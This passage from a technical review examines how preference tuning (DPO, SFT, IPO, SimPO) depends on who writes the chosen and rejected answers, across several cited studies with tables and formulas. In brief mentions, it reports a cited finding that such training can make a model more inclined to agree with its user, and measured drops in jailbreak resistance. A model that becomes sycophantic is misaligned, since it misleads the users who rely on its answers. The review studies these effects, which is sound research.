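The first dataset gives a rough idea of how much GPT-4-turbo's writing contributed, because there GPT-4-turbo only labelled the student's answers. With APO-zero, the student gained 4.65 points from its own judged answers and 7.65 from the revisions. The two gains were 5.35 and 5.95 on the August test, and 5.51 and 5.08 on AlpacaEval 2. Labels alone therefore produced at least 60% of the gain from revisions on every test, and on AlpacaEval 2 the teacher's text added nothing.

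About 4 of the 7.65 points came from the 267 questions in the quiz dataset TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Revised answers to general prompts could hardly have taught the student that many facts. It more likely learned to state what it already knew, or to phrase it in a way that GPT-3.5-turbo accepts. Its accuracy on the 231 MMLU questions fell by 4.7 points.

### Whether a revision is still imitation

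D'Oosterlinck and colleagues told GPT-4-turbo to make the student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything it did not correct. In their example, a user asks about a table of restaurants. The student first counts two in Paris and later three, and GPT-4-turbo corrects the first count. It also rewrites several sentences and adds that the city is famous for food, so its changes reflect its own writing style as well as the correction.

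The revisions were heavier than the instructions suggest. On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39% for two independent answers from the student and 24% for a student answer and a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer. A student trained on the revisions therefore saw a good deal of the teacher's wording.

SFT on those revisions gained only 0.65 points, but a better SFT run might have gained more from imitating them. After SFT, the student's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 6,100 characters longer on average, so it had probably stopped ending its answers properly. One possible cause is that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cut training answers off at 512 tokens, which removes the ending from long ones.

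The gain from revisions probably comes more from the comparison than from imitation, but the experiment does not establish this. The revised answers differ from the fresh ones in quality and style as well as in closeness to the rejected answer, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not report how good each set was. A further run could help separate these effects by keeping the revisions as the chosen answers and pairing each with a different answer from the student to the same prompt. If the gain disappeared, it must have come from the close match between the two answers. If it remained, the revised text itself would account for more of it.

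Another way to keep style out of the comparison is to have the student write both answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen answer for safety training of a small language model: refusals that people wrote and refusals that the student wrote under a system prompt to refuse. The developers adopted the second kind. The two answers in such a pair differ mainly in whether the model refuses, although the system prompt may also change the tone.

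### Why DPO and SFT parted on fresh answers

The fresh-answer dataset is close to the setting of Theorem 4.5 by Pan and colleagues, in which DPO approximates SFT on the chosen answers. But the student wrote the rejected answers only once, before training, so the match should weaken as training makes the student less likely to give those answers.

The formula for the DPO optimum shows how far this can go. With the reference model as the source of the rejected answers and $\beta=0.1$, it becomes

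$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{10}=\;\pi_w(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{9}$$

Suppose GPT-4-turbo gives an answer twice as often as the student does. SFT would raise the student to GPT-4-turbo's rate. The DPO optimum would multiply that rate by a further $2^9 = 512$ before rescaling. The multiplier is the same whether the answer is more typical of GPT-4-turbo because it is correct or because it opens with a phrase GPT-4-turbo often uses. Real training stops far short of the optimum but moves in this direction, and a fresh answer differs from the student's in many ways unrelated to quality.

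The training observations of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fit this account. On held-out pairs, answer probabilities under DPO at first moved as they did under APO-zero, which makes the chosen answer more likely. For the rest of training, they moved as they did under APO-down, which makes both answers less likely.

The 18 passes explain only part of the drop. The best DPO checkpoint on fresh answers was 5 points below the starting model, and the candidates included the one saved after the first pass (about 1,800 updates), so the model had already lost at least 5 points by then. Keeping the chosen answers probable did not prevent the drop, since APO-zero lost 1.70 points in June and 4.85 in August.

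Sharma and colleagues trained on similar pairs of GPT-4 and student answers, and saw little or no loss compared with SFT. The order of training may explain the difference. Their students had already been through SFT on GPT-4's answers, so the students' answers probably resembled GPT-4's in style, which left fewer irrelevant differences for DPO to exaggerate. Llama 3 8B Instruct went into DPO without that step. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues could have tested this explanation by running SFT on some of the fresh answers before DPO.

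In a separate experiment, comparisons made a student resemble its teachers more than SFT did. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its final answer. One version learned by SFT from real reasoning traces, and another by DPO from the same traces plus rejected ones. For each of four model families, a judge compared the reconstructions with the family's real reasoning. The judge preferred the reconstruction made from that family's own answer 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often after DPO than after SFT. Resemblance was the goal in this experiment, but the same effect could do harm in a student meant to be helpful.

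The student's probabilities did not predict the loss. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the probability curves for revisions and for fresh answers looked very similar, although one dataset led to their best result and the other to their worst.

### Raising the chosen answer or lowering the rejected one

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the answers rather than who wrote them. They took the student and the ranked answers from their online DPO experiment, labelled the five answers to each prompt best, high, medium, low and worst, and ran ordinary DPO on different pairs. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst answer always rejected, changing the chosen answer from low to best raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best answer always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. They concluded that the chosen answer's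 quality largely determines the result.

That conclusion depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows both effects on all five tests, along with the SFT run described earlier, which used the same best answers.

| Test | Before | SFT on best | DPO, best over worst | Gain from better chosen answers (low to best) | Gain from worse rejected answers (high to worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
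| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 64.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

On GSM8K and IFEval, making the rejected answer worse helped slightly more than making the chosen answer better. With training on UltraFeedback prompts, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval rose at every step as the rejected answer got worse, although Pan and colleagues saw no steady trend. The scores don't show this rise with their other, much smaller set of prompts, from Open Assistant 2.

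The SFT column is more relevant to imitation. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on the best answers achieved 97% of the gain from DPO that paired the best answer with the worst, and it beat DPO with any of the other three rejected answers. On MMLU and IFEval, SFT slightly lowered the score, while DPO raised it by about 3 points. Imitation can therefore account for nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, a conversational test judged by a model, but for none of the gain in knowledge or instruction-following. Pan and colleagues ran SFT only on the best answers, not on the low, medium or high ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of better chosen answers also comes from imitation.

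Improving the chosen answer while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. They compared datasets that had nearly the same average gap but differed in how good both answers were.

| Chosen answers' mean reward | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
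| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Better answers added 8.7 points in the first two rows and 7.1 in the last two, with the reward gap held roughly constant. This is the test for imitation proposed earlier, and the result is fairly strong evidence of imitation, though an equal reward gap does not guarantee that the two answers differ in the same way in the better pairs as in the worse ones.

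They then kept the chosen answers the same and swapped in different rejected ones. Widening the reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. These effects are small, but the preferences were already fairly clear at the narrower gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a reward advantage of 1.34 wins 79% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 1.92 wins 87%. The experiment therefore shows that making a fairly clear preference clearer adds little, but it doesn't test near-ties.

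Pan and colleagues use their formula to give a reason to expect this. If two sources of rejected answers differ only in answers that the chosen source almost never gives, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities for those answers is close to zero for both sources. The student learns to avoid those answers either way, so making bad rejected answers worse changes little.

All of these results rely on one reward model's scores to measure answer quality. Pan and colleagues defend this choice with a test on 10,000 prompts for which the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the answers differently. DPO worked better with the reward model's rankings. This shows only that the rankings are useful. The reward model could still share some preferences with the judge in AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where the chosen answer mattered most.

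Such disagreements are common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. So a different scorer might have put many of Pan and colleagues' answers in a different tier.

The highest-scoring answer may also not be the best one to learn from. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compares answers from 30 teachers for six base models on six tasks. Even among correct answers, the strongest teacher's were not always the most useful, and choosing answers that suited the student worked better. The paper covers training on single answers, but the preferred answer in a pair could have the same problem.

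### Changing only the author of the rejected answers

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly challenge Pan and colleagues' view that rejected answers matter little. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, they kept the teacher's chosen answers fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the programming experiments, they trained each student with SFT on 75,752 GPT-4o solutions, then with DPO on 24,248 new problems. For each new problem, the chosen answer was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected answer was a program that failed at least one test.

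Cai and colleagues found that, at every student size, failures from smaller models worked better as rejected answers than the student's own failures, which are a common choice because they are the mistakes the student needs to unlearn. For the 14-billion-parameter student, they replaced rejected answers from the original 14-billion-parameter model with answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of programs that passed rose from 59.7% to 63.3%, and mixtures of the two sources scored in between. Rejected answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the same student's score by 3.1 points on programming and 1.9 on mathematics.

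Imitation of GPT-4o cannot explain these differences, because the chosen answers never changed. The differences are about as large as the 2.9 points that Pan and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected answers and compared the effect with a larger one. Cai and colleagues studied the effect of the rejected answers alone, and changed who wrote them while making sure that they were always wrong.

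The controls help to show what the rejected answers contributed.

- *No rejected answers.* More SFT on the chosen answers gave a baseline for imitation.
- *Gibberish of the same length.* This did about as well as SFT for the three larger students and better for the smallest.
- *Real failures moved to the wrong prompts.* These beat gibberish at every size, by up to 1.28 points.
- *The same misplaced failures with their code tokens shuffled.* These also beat gibberish at every size, by up to 0.73 points.

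The gibberish result fits Pan and colleagues' argument. No teacher would write gibberish, so lowering its probability teaches the student almost nothing, and most of the effect comes from raising the probability of the chosen answers. The last two controls are harder to reconcile with the usual idea of preference learning, because a program written for another problem cannot show the student which solution to this problem is better, and shuffled code is not a program. Part of the benefit must come from something more general, perhaps from training the student away from the kind of code that small models write.

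Cai and colleagues also found that rejected answers worked better when the student was unlikely to write them. They drew eight failed answers per prompt from one source model and selected either likely or unlikely ones, matched for length and for the share of tests passed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source model, students scored 63.1% after training with the unlikely failures and 61.9% with the likely ones. One reason may be that DPO against a student's own answers begins as further SFT on the teacher's. These students had already learned from tens of thousands of GPT-4o solutions, so they had less to gain from further SFT. But unlikely rejected answers cannot always be better, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best result from a revision dataset in which the rejected answers were the student's own.

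### Choosing a pair from thirty models

Most developers don't control each answer this closely. They collect answers from many models and choose which two to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ways to choose the pair. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered the UltraFeedback prompts, and Qwen3 235B scored the answers from 1 to 5. The student was again the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint.

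The table shows five selection methods. Two of them use a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty and draws a plausible score for each answer. Double Thompson sampling picks the highest-scoring answer from each of two draws. Melikidze and colleagues introduced a version that picks the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another. The last three columns give the average gain in points across four tests for DPO and two other preference-tuning losses.

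| Pair | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Two likely to be best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Highest and lowest score | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |

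With DPO, the student improved less from pairs of two excellent answers than from random pairs, even though the chosen answers in the excellent pairs were better. If the gains came from imitating the chosen answers, the excellent pairs should have worked better. The result also covers near-ties, which Pan and colleagues' experiment did not include. Together, the two experiments suggest that DPO needs a clear gap between the answers, but that widening it beyond some point helps little. The pairs with the widest gap did slightly worse than two kinds of pair with narrower gaps. Geng and colleagues attribute more to the gap than Pan and colleagues do, a conflict discussed in the next section.

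The advantage of wide gaps depends partly on the loss. With IPO, pairs of two excellent answers produced a gain of 12.8 points, about the same as random pairs. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, while the student's score for following instructions fell by 7 points. So the claim that pairs of strong answers produce little gain holds for DPO, at least with the settings used here, but not for preference tuning in general.

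The chosen answers in the pairs from the two Qwen models scored almost the same as those in the random pairs, yet the gain with DPO was three times as large. The wider gap between chosen and rejected answers may explain this. Another possible reason is that all of the chosen answers came from one model, and a student can more easily imitate one consistent style than a mixture of thirty. AlpacaEval 2, where style matters most, contributed much of the lead. Without it, the average gain was 7.7 points for the Qwen pairs and 8.3 for the likely best and likely worst.

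In a final test, Melikidze and colleagues used the likely-best and likely-worst method with DPO but restricted the pool of models. The student gained 11.2 points with all thirty models, but only 1.7 with the fifteen largest, which had at least 27 billion parameters. It gained 7.3 with the fifteen smallest and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest combined. Removing the weaker half of the pool cost the student most of its gain, although the strongest models were still there to copy. They did not run SFT on the chosen answers from the larger half, which would show whether the student had little to learn from those answers or whether DPO needed worse answers to pair with them.

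## Preference pairs made without a stronger model

When Melikidze and colleagues removed the weaker models from the pool, their student lost most of its gain. If DPO depends so much on worse answers, developers might be able to leave out the stronger model instead. Geng and colleagues tried this by training students on pairs whose chosen answer was no better than what the student could already write. Their "delta learning hypothesis" holds that such pairs can still improve the student, because it can learn from the difference between the two answers and surpass both. SFT on the same chosen answers should have no effect or make the student worse.

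### Learning from answers no better than the student's

The experiment with bold headings shows how far a student can overshoot its data. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
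| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The student that preferred three headings to two ended up putting nearly every word in bold. It had learned "more headings", and nothing in its data told it when to stop. So a student can learn a direction from two answers that are both below its own level, though the result may be useless. (The figure for SFT on nine headings is odd, since pure imitation should have settled near nine. A few runaway answers may have raised the average.)

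To test real quality, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B in Chatbot Arena. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, an older open model. They trained two Llama models on the remaining answers and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
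| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The results of SFT on the same answers make imitation an unlikely explanation for the DPO gains. But GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, so the training still involved a stronger model.

In the next experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and its smaller relative Llama 3.2 3B each answered 50,000 prompts. The 8B model then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's, with no judge involved. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. This is the purest matched-capability control in the paper because the student had no stronger model to copy.

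The effect is also very small. Seven of the eight scores rose, but half of the net gain came from IFEval, where *Olmo 3* reports that repeated runs of one model typically differ by about 0.9 points. The 1.1-point difference between the two label orders is more persuasive than the 0.4-point gain, because both runs used the same text and differed only in which response was labeled as preferred.

Geng and colleagues cite two earlier papers as preliminary evidence for the idea. In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), models improved on some tasks after learning to prefer wrong answers to ones that were further from the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) aligns a 7-billion-parameter model using the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after alignment.

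### The Tülu 3 recipe without its strong models

The large-scale experiment started from the SFT checkpoint of the 8B Tülu 3 model and used the same recipe's prompts, which numbered 264,806 after deduplication. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original Tülu 3 data. Training on the new pairs still raised the 8B model's average over eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0.

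The 0.4-point lead means little, because 63.4 is the best of five random seeds (Lambert and colleagues also picked the best of several). The 6.2-point gain is too large to have come from picking seeds. Geng and colleagues got a similar result with OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 on pairs from the same two Qwen models and to 54.8 on the data from its own recipe. SimPO, another preference-tuning loss, also improved the Tülu 3 checkpoint, by 5.2 points.

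It is less clear whether this counts as training without a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, almost the same as the student, but it beats the student on seven of the eleven tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 to the student's 31.2. The table splits the gains by whether the model that wrote the chosen answers outscored the student on that test. It also includes two other pairs used to train the same checkpoint.

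| Pair | Tests where the chosen author was better | Mean gain on those tests | Mean gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 7 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 4 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 1 | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The student gained much more where it had a better model to copy, which looks like imitation, but the results on MATH, the most suspicious case, fit that explanation badly. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores 41.6 on MATH, wrote the chosen responses, the student reached 39.9. When the 3B model, which scores 63.1, wrote them, the student reached 42.6. The teacher's score was 21.5 points higher, but the student's was only 2.7 points higher. The original Tülu 3 data, with answers from far stronger models, also took the student to 42.6. If the student were learning mathematics from its teacher, a stronger teacher should have helped more. The pairs may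 instead have taught it to use skills it already had, for instance by working through a problem before answering. On some prompts, the larger Qwen model reasons step by step where the smaller one gives only an answer.

The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B are the best evidence that a student can surpass its chosen answers. The 1.5B model is worse than the student on nine tests, level on one and better only on MATH. It scores 66.2 on GSM8K, but the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8 after training on these pairs. It scores 46.5 on TruthfulQA, and the student's score rose from 46.8 to 52.1. Both coding scores fell by about two points, and the average gain was only 2.1.

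The SFT results are another reason to doubt that imitation caused most of the gain. When Geng and colleagues trained the student directly on answers from Qwen models of various sizes, the student improved only if the model that wrote them was stronger overall than the student. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen responses improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. They report these SFT results only as averages over eleven tests, so it is unclear whether SFT on the 3B model's answers would by itself have raised the MATH score.

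The student's earlier training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Tülu 3 checkpoint had already learned from answers by GPT-4o and other strong models, and the weak pairs may have drawn out what it learned then. If so, the stronger models still matter, but at an earlier stage. The small teachers may also have learned from a stronger model. *Olmo 3* says that the Qwen 3 models learned from Qwen's largest model, and the same could be true of Qwen 2.5. A cleaner test would start from a student fine-tuned only on text by people and take the weaker answers from smaller models trained in the same way.

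### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also built a preference dataset from every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. This gave 21 datasets of 100,000 prompts each. They measured the quality gap in each dataset by having GPT-4o score a sample of answers from 1 to 5.

The student's gain grew with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B both lie on the flat part of this curve, which would explain why they did equally well.

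Training on 72B answers over 32B answers, or 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before. This is hard to explain by imitation, because the chosen answers came from the strongest model in the experiment. During training, the student became less likely to give both the rejected answers and the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student is then moving away from good behaviour. The same effect may explain why Melikidze and colleagues found a small gain from the fifteen largest models in their pool.

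The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to a point. Pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B did worse than their quality gap predicted, probably because that model is so much weaker than the student. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. Geng and colleagues compared the best dataset for each of these models, which if anything favours the large ones, because the 72B model had six possible partners and the 1.5B model had one.

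A model that is much better than another overall can still be worse on a particular trait. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After training on pairs of their answers, the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to this reversed gap, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 82.0 on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the 3B model resists jailbreaks better. Imitation doesn't explain all the results either, because the student stayed at 89.2 when the chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores only 71.1. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts that all of these datasets share may be partly responsible.

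### Labels without a strong judge

The size rule, which labels the larger model's answer as better, requires no judge. To test the effect of using one, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Its labels matched the size rule's 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. GPT-4o's labels led to better results on TruthfulQA but worse ones on AlpacaEval 2, where the student's answers were about 200 characters longer and were probably penalised by the length correction.

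A strong judge added nothing overall in this case. The size rule works only when one model is reliably better than the other, which is usually true within a model family but often isn't across families.

Earlier work used weaker judges but still relied on a judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that AI feedback could improve a student beyond its SFT starting point even when the labeller was no larger than the student. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers, tuned it on the resulting pairs and repeated the process. Both approaches need a model that can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can write one. Pairing a model's answers with those of a smaller model doesn't need this, because the preference label comes from which model wrote each answer.

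### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a random list of $d$ numbers, and a hidden vector $\theta^*$ determines its correct class. Every model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, then

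$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha$$

If a student is right 80% of the time, the angle between its vector and the true one is 36 degrees. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the corresponding cosines for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels, with $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$. Training raises the probability of the chosen teacher's label and lowers the probability of the rejected teacher's label. When the teachers agree on an input, these effects cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On average, each step moves the student in the direction of the chosen teacher's vector minus the rejected teacher's, with both vectors first scaled to length one.

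Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the three scaled vectors that are perpendicular to the truth. These represent the models' errors. A small move in the direction above makes the student more accurate exactly when

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle\;>\;0$$

The first term is the teachers' difference in skill, scaled by how much the student has left to learn. The second term measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors. Training would make the student's errors worse if the two align. The condition doesn't require either teacher to be as good as the student. By the theorem, if the condition holds and $d$ is large enough, training with small steps and stopping at the right time improves the student with high probability.

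The proof assumes randomly drawn teachers, so their errors are mostly unrelated and remain when one teacher is subtracted from the other. These leftover errors rarely line up with the student's own errors, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Errors that the teachers share do cancel, but the proof doesn't rely on this. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once the number of dimensions, $d$, exceeds 2,000.

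The theorem explains why weak pairs can help, but not why SFT on the same answers hurts. In this model, a little imitation of a weak teacher also helps, much as averaging two independent guesses does. The table covers the same example for a very large $d$, with the teachers' errors unrelated to the student's. These figures follow from the geometry and are not in the paper.

| Training, from 80% accuracy | Best accuracy along the way | Accuracy if training never stops |
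|---|---|---|
| Imitate the 70% teacher | 81.8% | 70% |
| Prefer the 70% teacher to the 60% one, unrelated errors | 80.2% | 57% |
| Prefer the 70% teacher to the 60% one, errors in the same direction | 87.4% | 85% |

When the teachers' errors are unrelated, the case the theorem covers, the pair is less useful than imitating the better teacher. The pair has a large advantage only when the teachers make the same kinds of mistakes, so that subtraction removes most of them. Two models from one family, trained on similar data, plausibly make similar mistakes. If this carries over to language models, choosing a partner from the same family matters more than the theorem suggests. One could test this by pairing the model that writes the chosen responses with an equally weak partner from another family.

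### Olmo 3's stronger teacher

*Olmo 3* (December 2025) applied the idea to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Its developers did this because few open models showed their reasoning, so a judge would have had little to choose from. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The table shows averages over ten tests for a 7-billion-parameter student.

| Model | Average |
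|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Student before | 70.3 |
| Student after SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The pattern matches the one Geng and colleagues found, but this is not a matched-capability control, because Qwen3 32B beats the student on all ten tests, by as much as 22.6 points on one coding test. Even so, SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered all of the student's scores.

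*Olmo 3* conjectures that the chosen answers were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from, many of which came from the strong reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. That is possible, but the student was still well below Qwen3 32B, so imitating it perfectly would have helped. SFT may instead have disrupted a heavily trained model by pulling it toward a different style of reasoning, and a poorly chosen learning rate would have made this worse. The failure of SFT therefore shows that this way of imitating the teacher didn't work, but the student may still have had more to learn from it.

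DPO raised seven of the ten scores, with the largest gains in competition mathematics and coding. The student's IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, even though Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B by 25 points on that test. Neither imitation nor the quality gap predicts this drop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the pairs can also make a student more inclined to agree with its user.

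After DPO, the student was also more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts. *Olmo 3* takes this as a sign that DPO extended what the model could do and did not just make its best answers more frequent. This is some evidence that the gains don't come only from drawing out what the student had learned earlier by imitation, although a model may know how to solve a problem that it fails 32 times in a row. The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The student reached 74.1 when reinforcement learning followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly, though each score comes from a single run.

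### When pairs from two models fail

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), a later study, challenges these results. The researchers started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always preferring the larger model's answer. They then trained seven students on the old and new versions. The table shows the change in each student's average score, over four tests for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the others.

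| Student | Many models, with judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Mean of five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | |
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 |

Curci and colleagues think the students learned to recognise the author. Suppose the chosen author uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the rejected author in 40%. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are these two rates, then guessing that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and tossing a coin when the answers don't differ, is right with probability

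$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

which is 65% in this case. More data from the same two models does nothing to weaken the clue. With a large pool, an author that likes bullet points writes the chosen answer for some prompts and the rejected one for others, so the clue becomes less useful. This agrees with the formula of Pan and colleagues, in which DPO rewards whatever is typical of the chosen source, whether or not it is good.

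Several observations fit this explanation. During training, students ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27% more often with single-pair data than with the judged data, yet improved less on the tests. Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's 82% of the time. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell two models' answers apart fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

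Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models instead of removing these clues directly. They again used no judge, and labelled each answer by how well the model that wrote it scored on three benchmarks. This raised the average gain above that of single pairs for three of the four students, to between 0.54 and 2.00 points. Much of the improvement was on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points while losing about 0.9 points on average across the other six tests. Using a greater variety of models therefore seems to help, but it recovers only part of the gain from the judged data.

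These results don't refute those of Geng and colleagues, because Curci and colleagues did not test weak teachers. Most of the models that wrote the chosen answers were far stronger than the students, and so were some that wrote the rejected answers. For example, Mistral 7B was trained to avoid answers from Gemma 2 9B, even though Gemma averages 72.8 on three benchmarks and Mistral averages 44.4. That preference pair resembles the 72B and 32B pair that hurt the Tülu 3 student. Curci and colleagues also didn't run SFT on the chosen answers, so it is unclear what imitation would have achieved. But the results count against the idea that preference tuning reliably passes on a teacher's ability, since strong chosen answers did so little.

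It is still puzzling that preferring Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B changed the students' averages by less than 0.7 points, when the same two models produced large gains for Melikidze and colleagues and a useful one for *Olmo 3*. The explanation must lie partly in the students or the training. Curci and colleagues made 1,000 updates per run, while Geng and colleagues made at least 3,000, with smaller batches. High learning rates badly damaged students trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues extended their search down to a rate of $10^{-8}$. At that rate, 1,000 updates may barely change a model, which could explain some of the results near zero.

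Answer length may also have mattered. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked well for the Tülu 3 student, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit, so the student could not lower its loss just by writing more. Among the pairs in the 2026 study, OLMo 2 32B over 1B had almost no difference in length and produced the largest average gain across the five students tested with all five pairs. That gain was only about 0.7 points, however, and the same pair made OLMo 2 1B slightly worse.

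The choice of tests explains little of the conflict between the two studies. Both used IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and on these tests the Tülu 3 student gained 7 to 11 points from its Qwen 2.5 pairs. The most useful next experiment would be to train OLMo 2 1B on those pairs, or OLMo 2 7B on the pairs that failed.

### Whether the chosen answers need to be good

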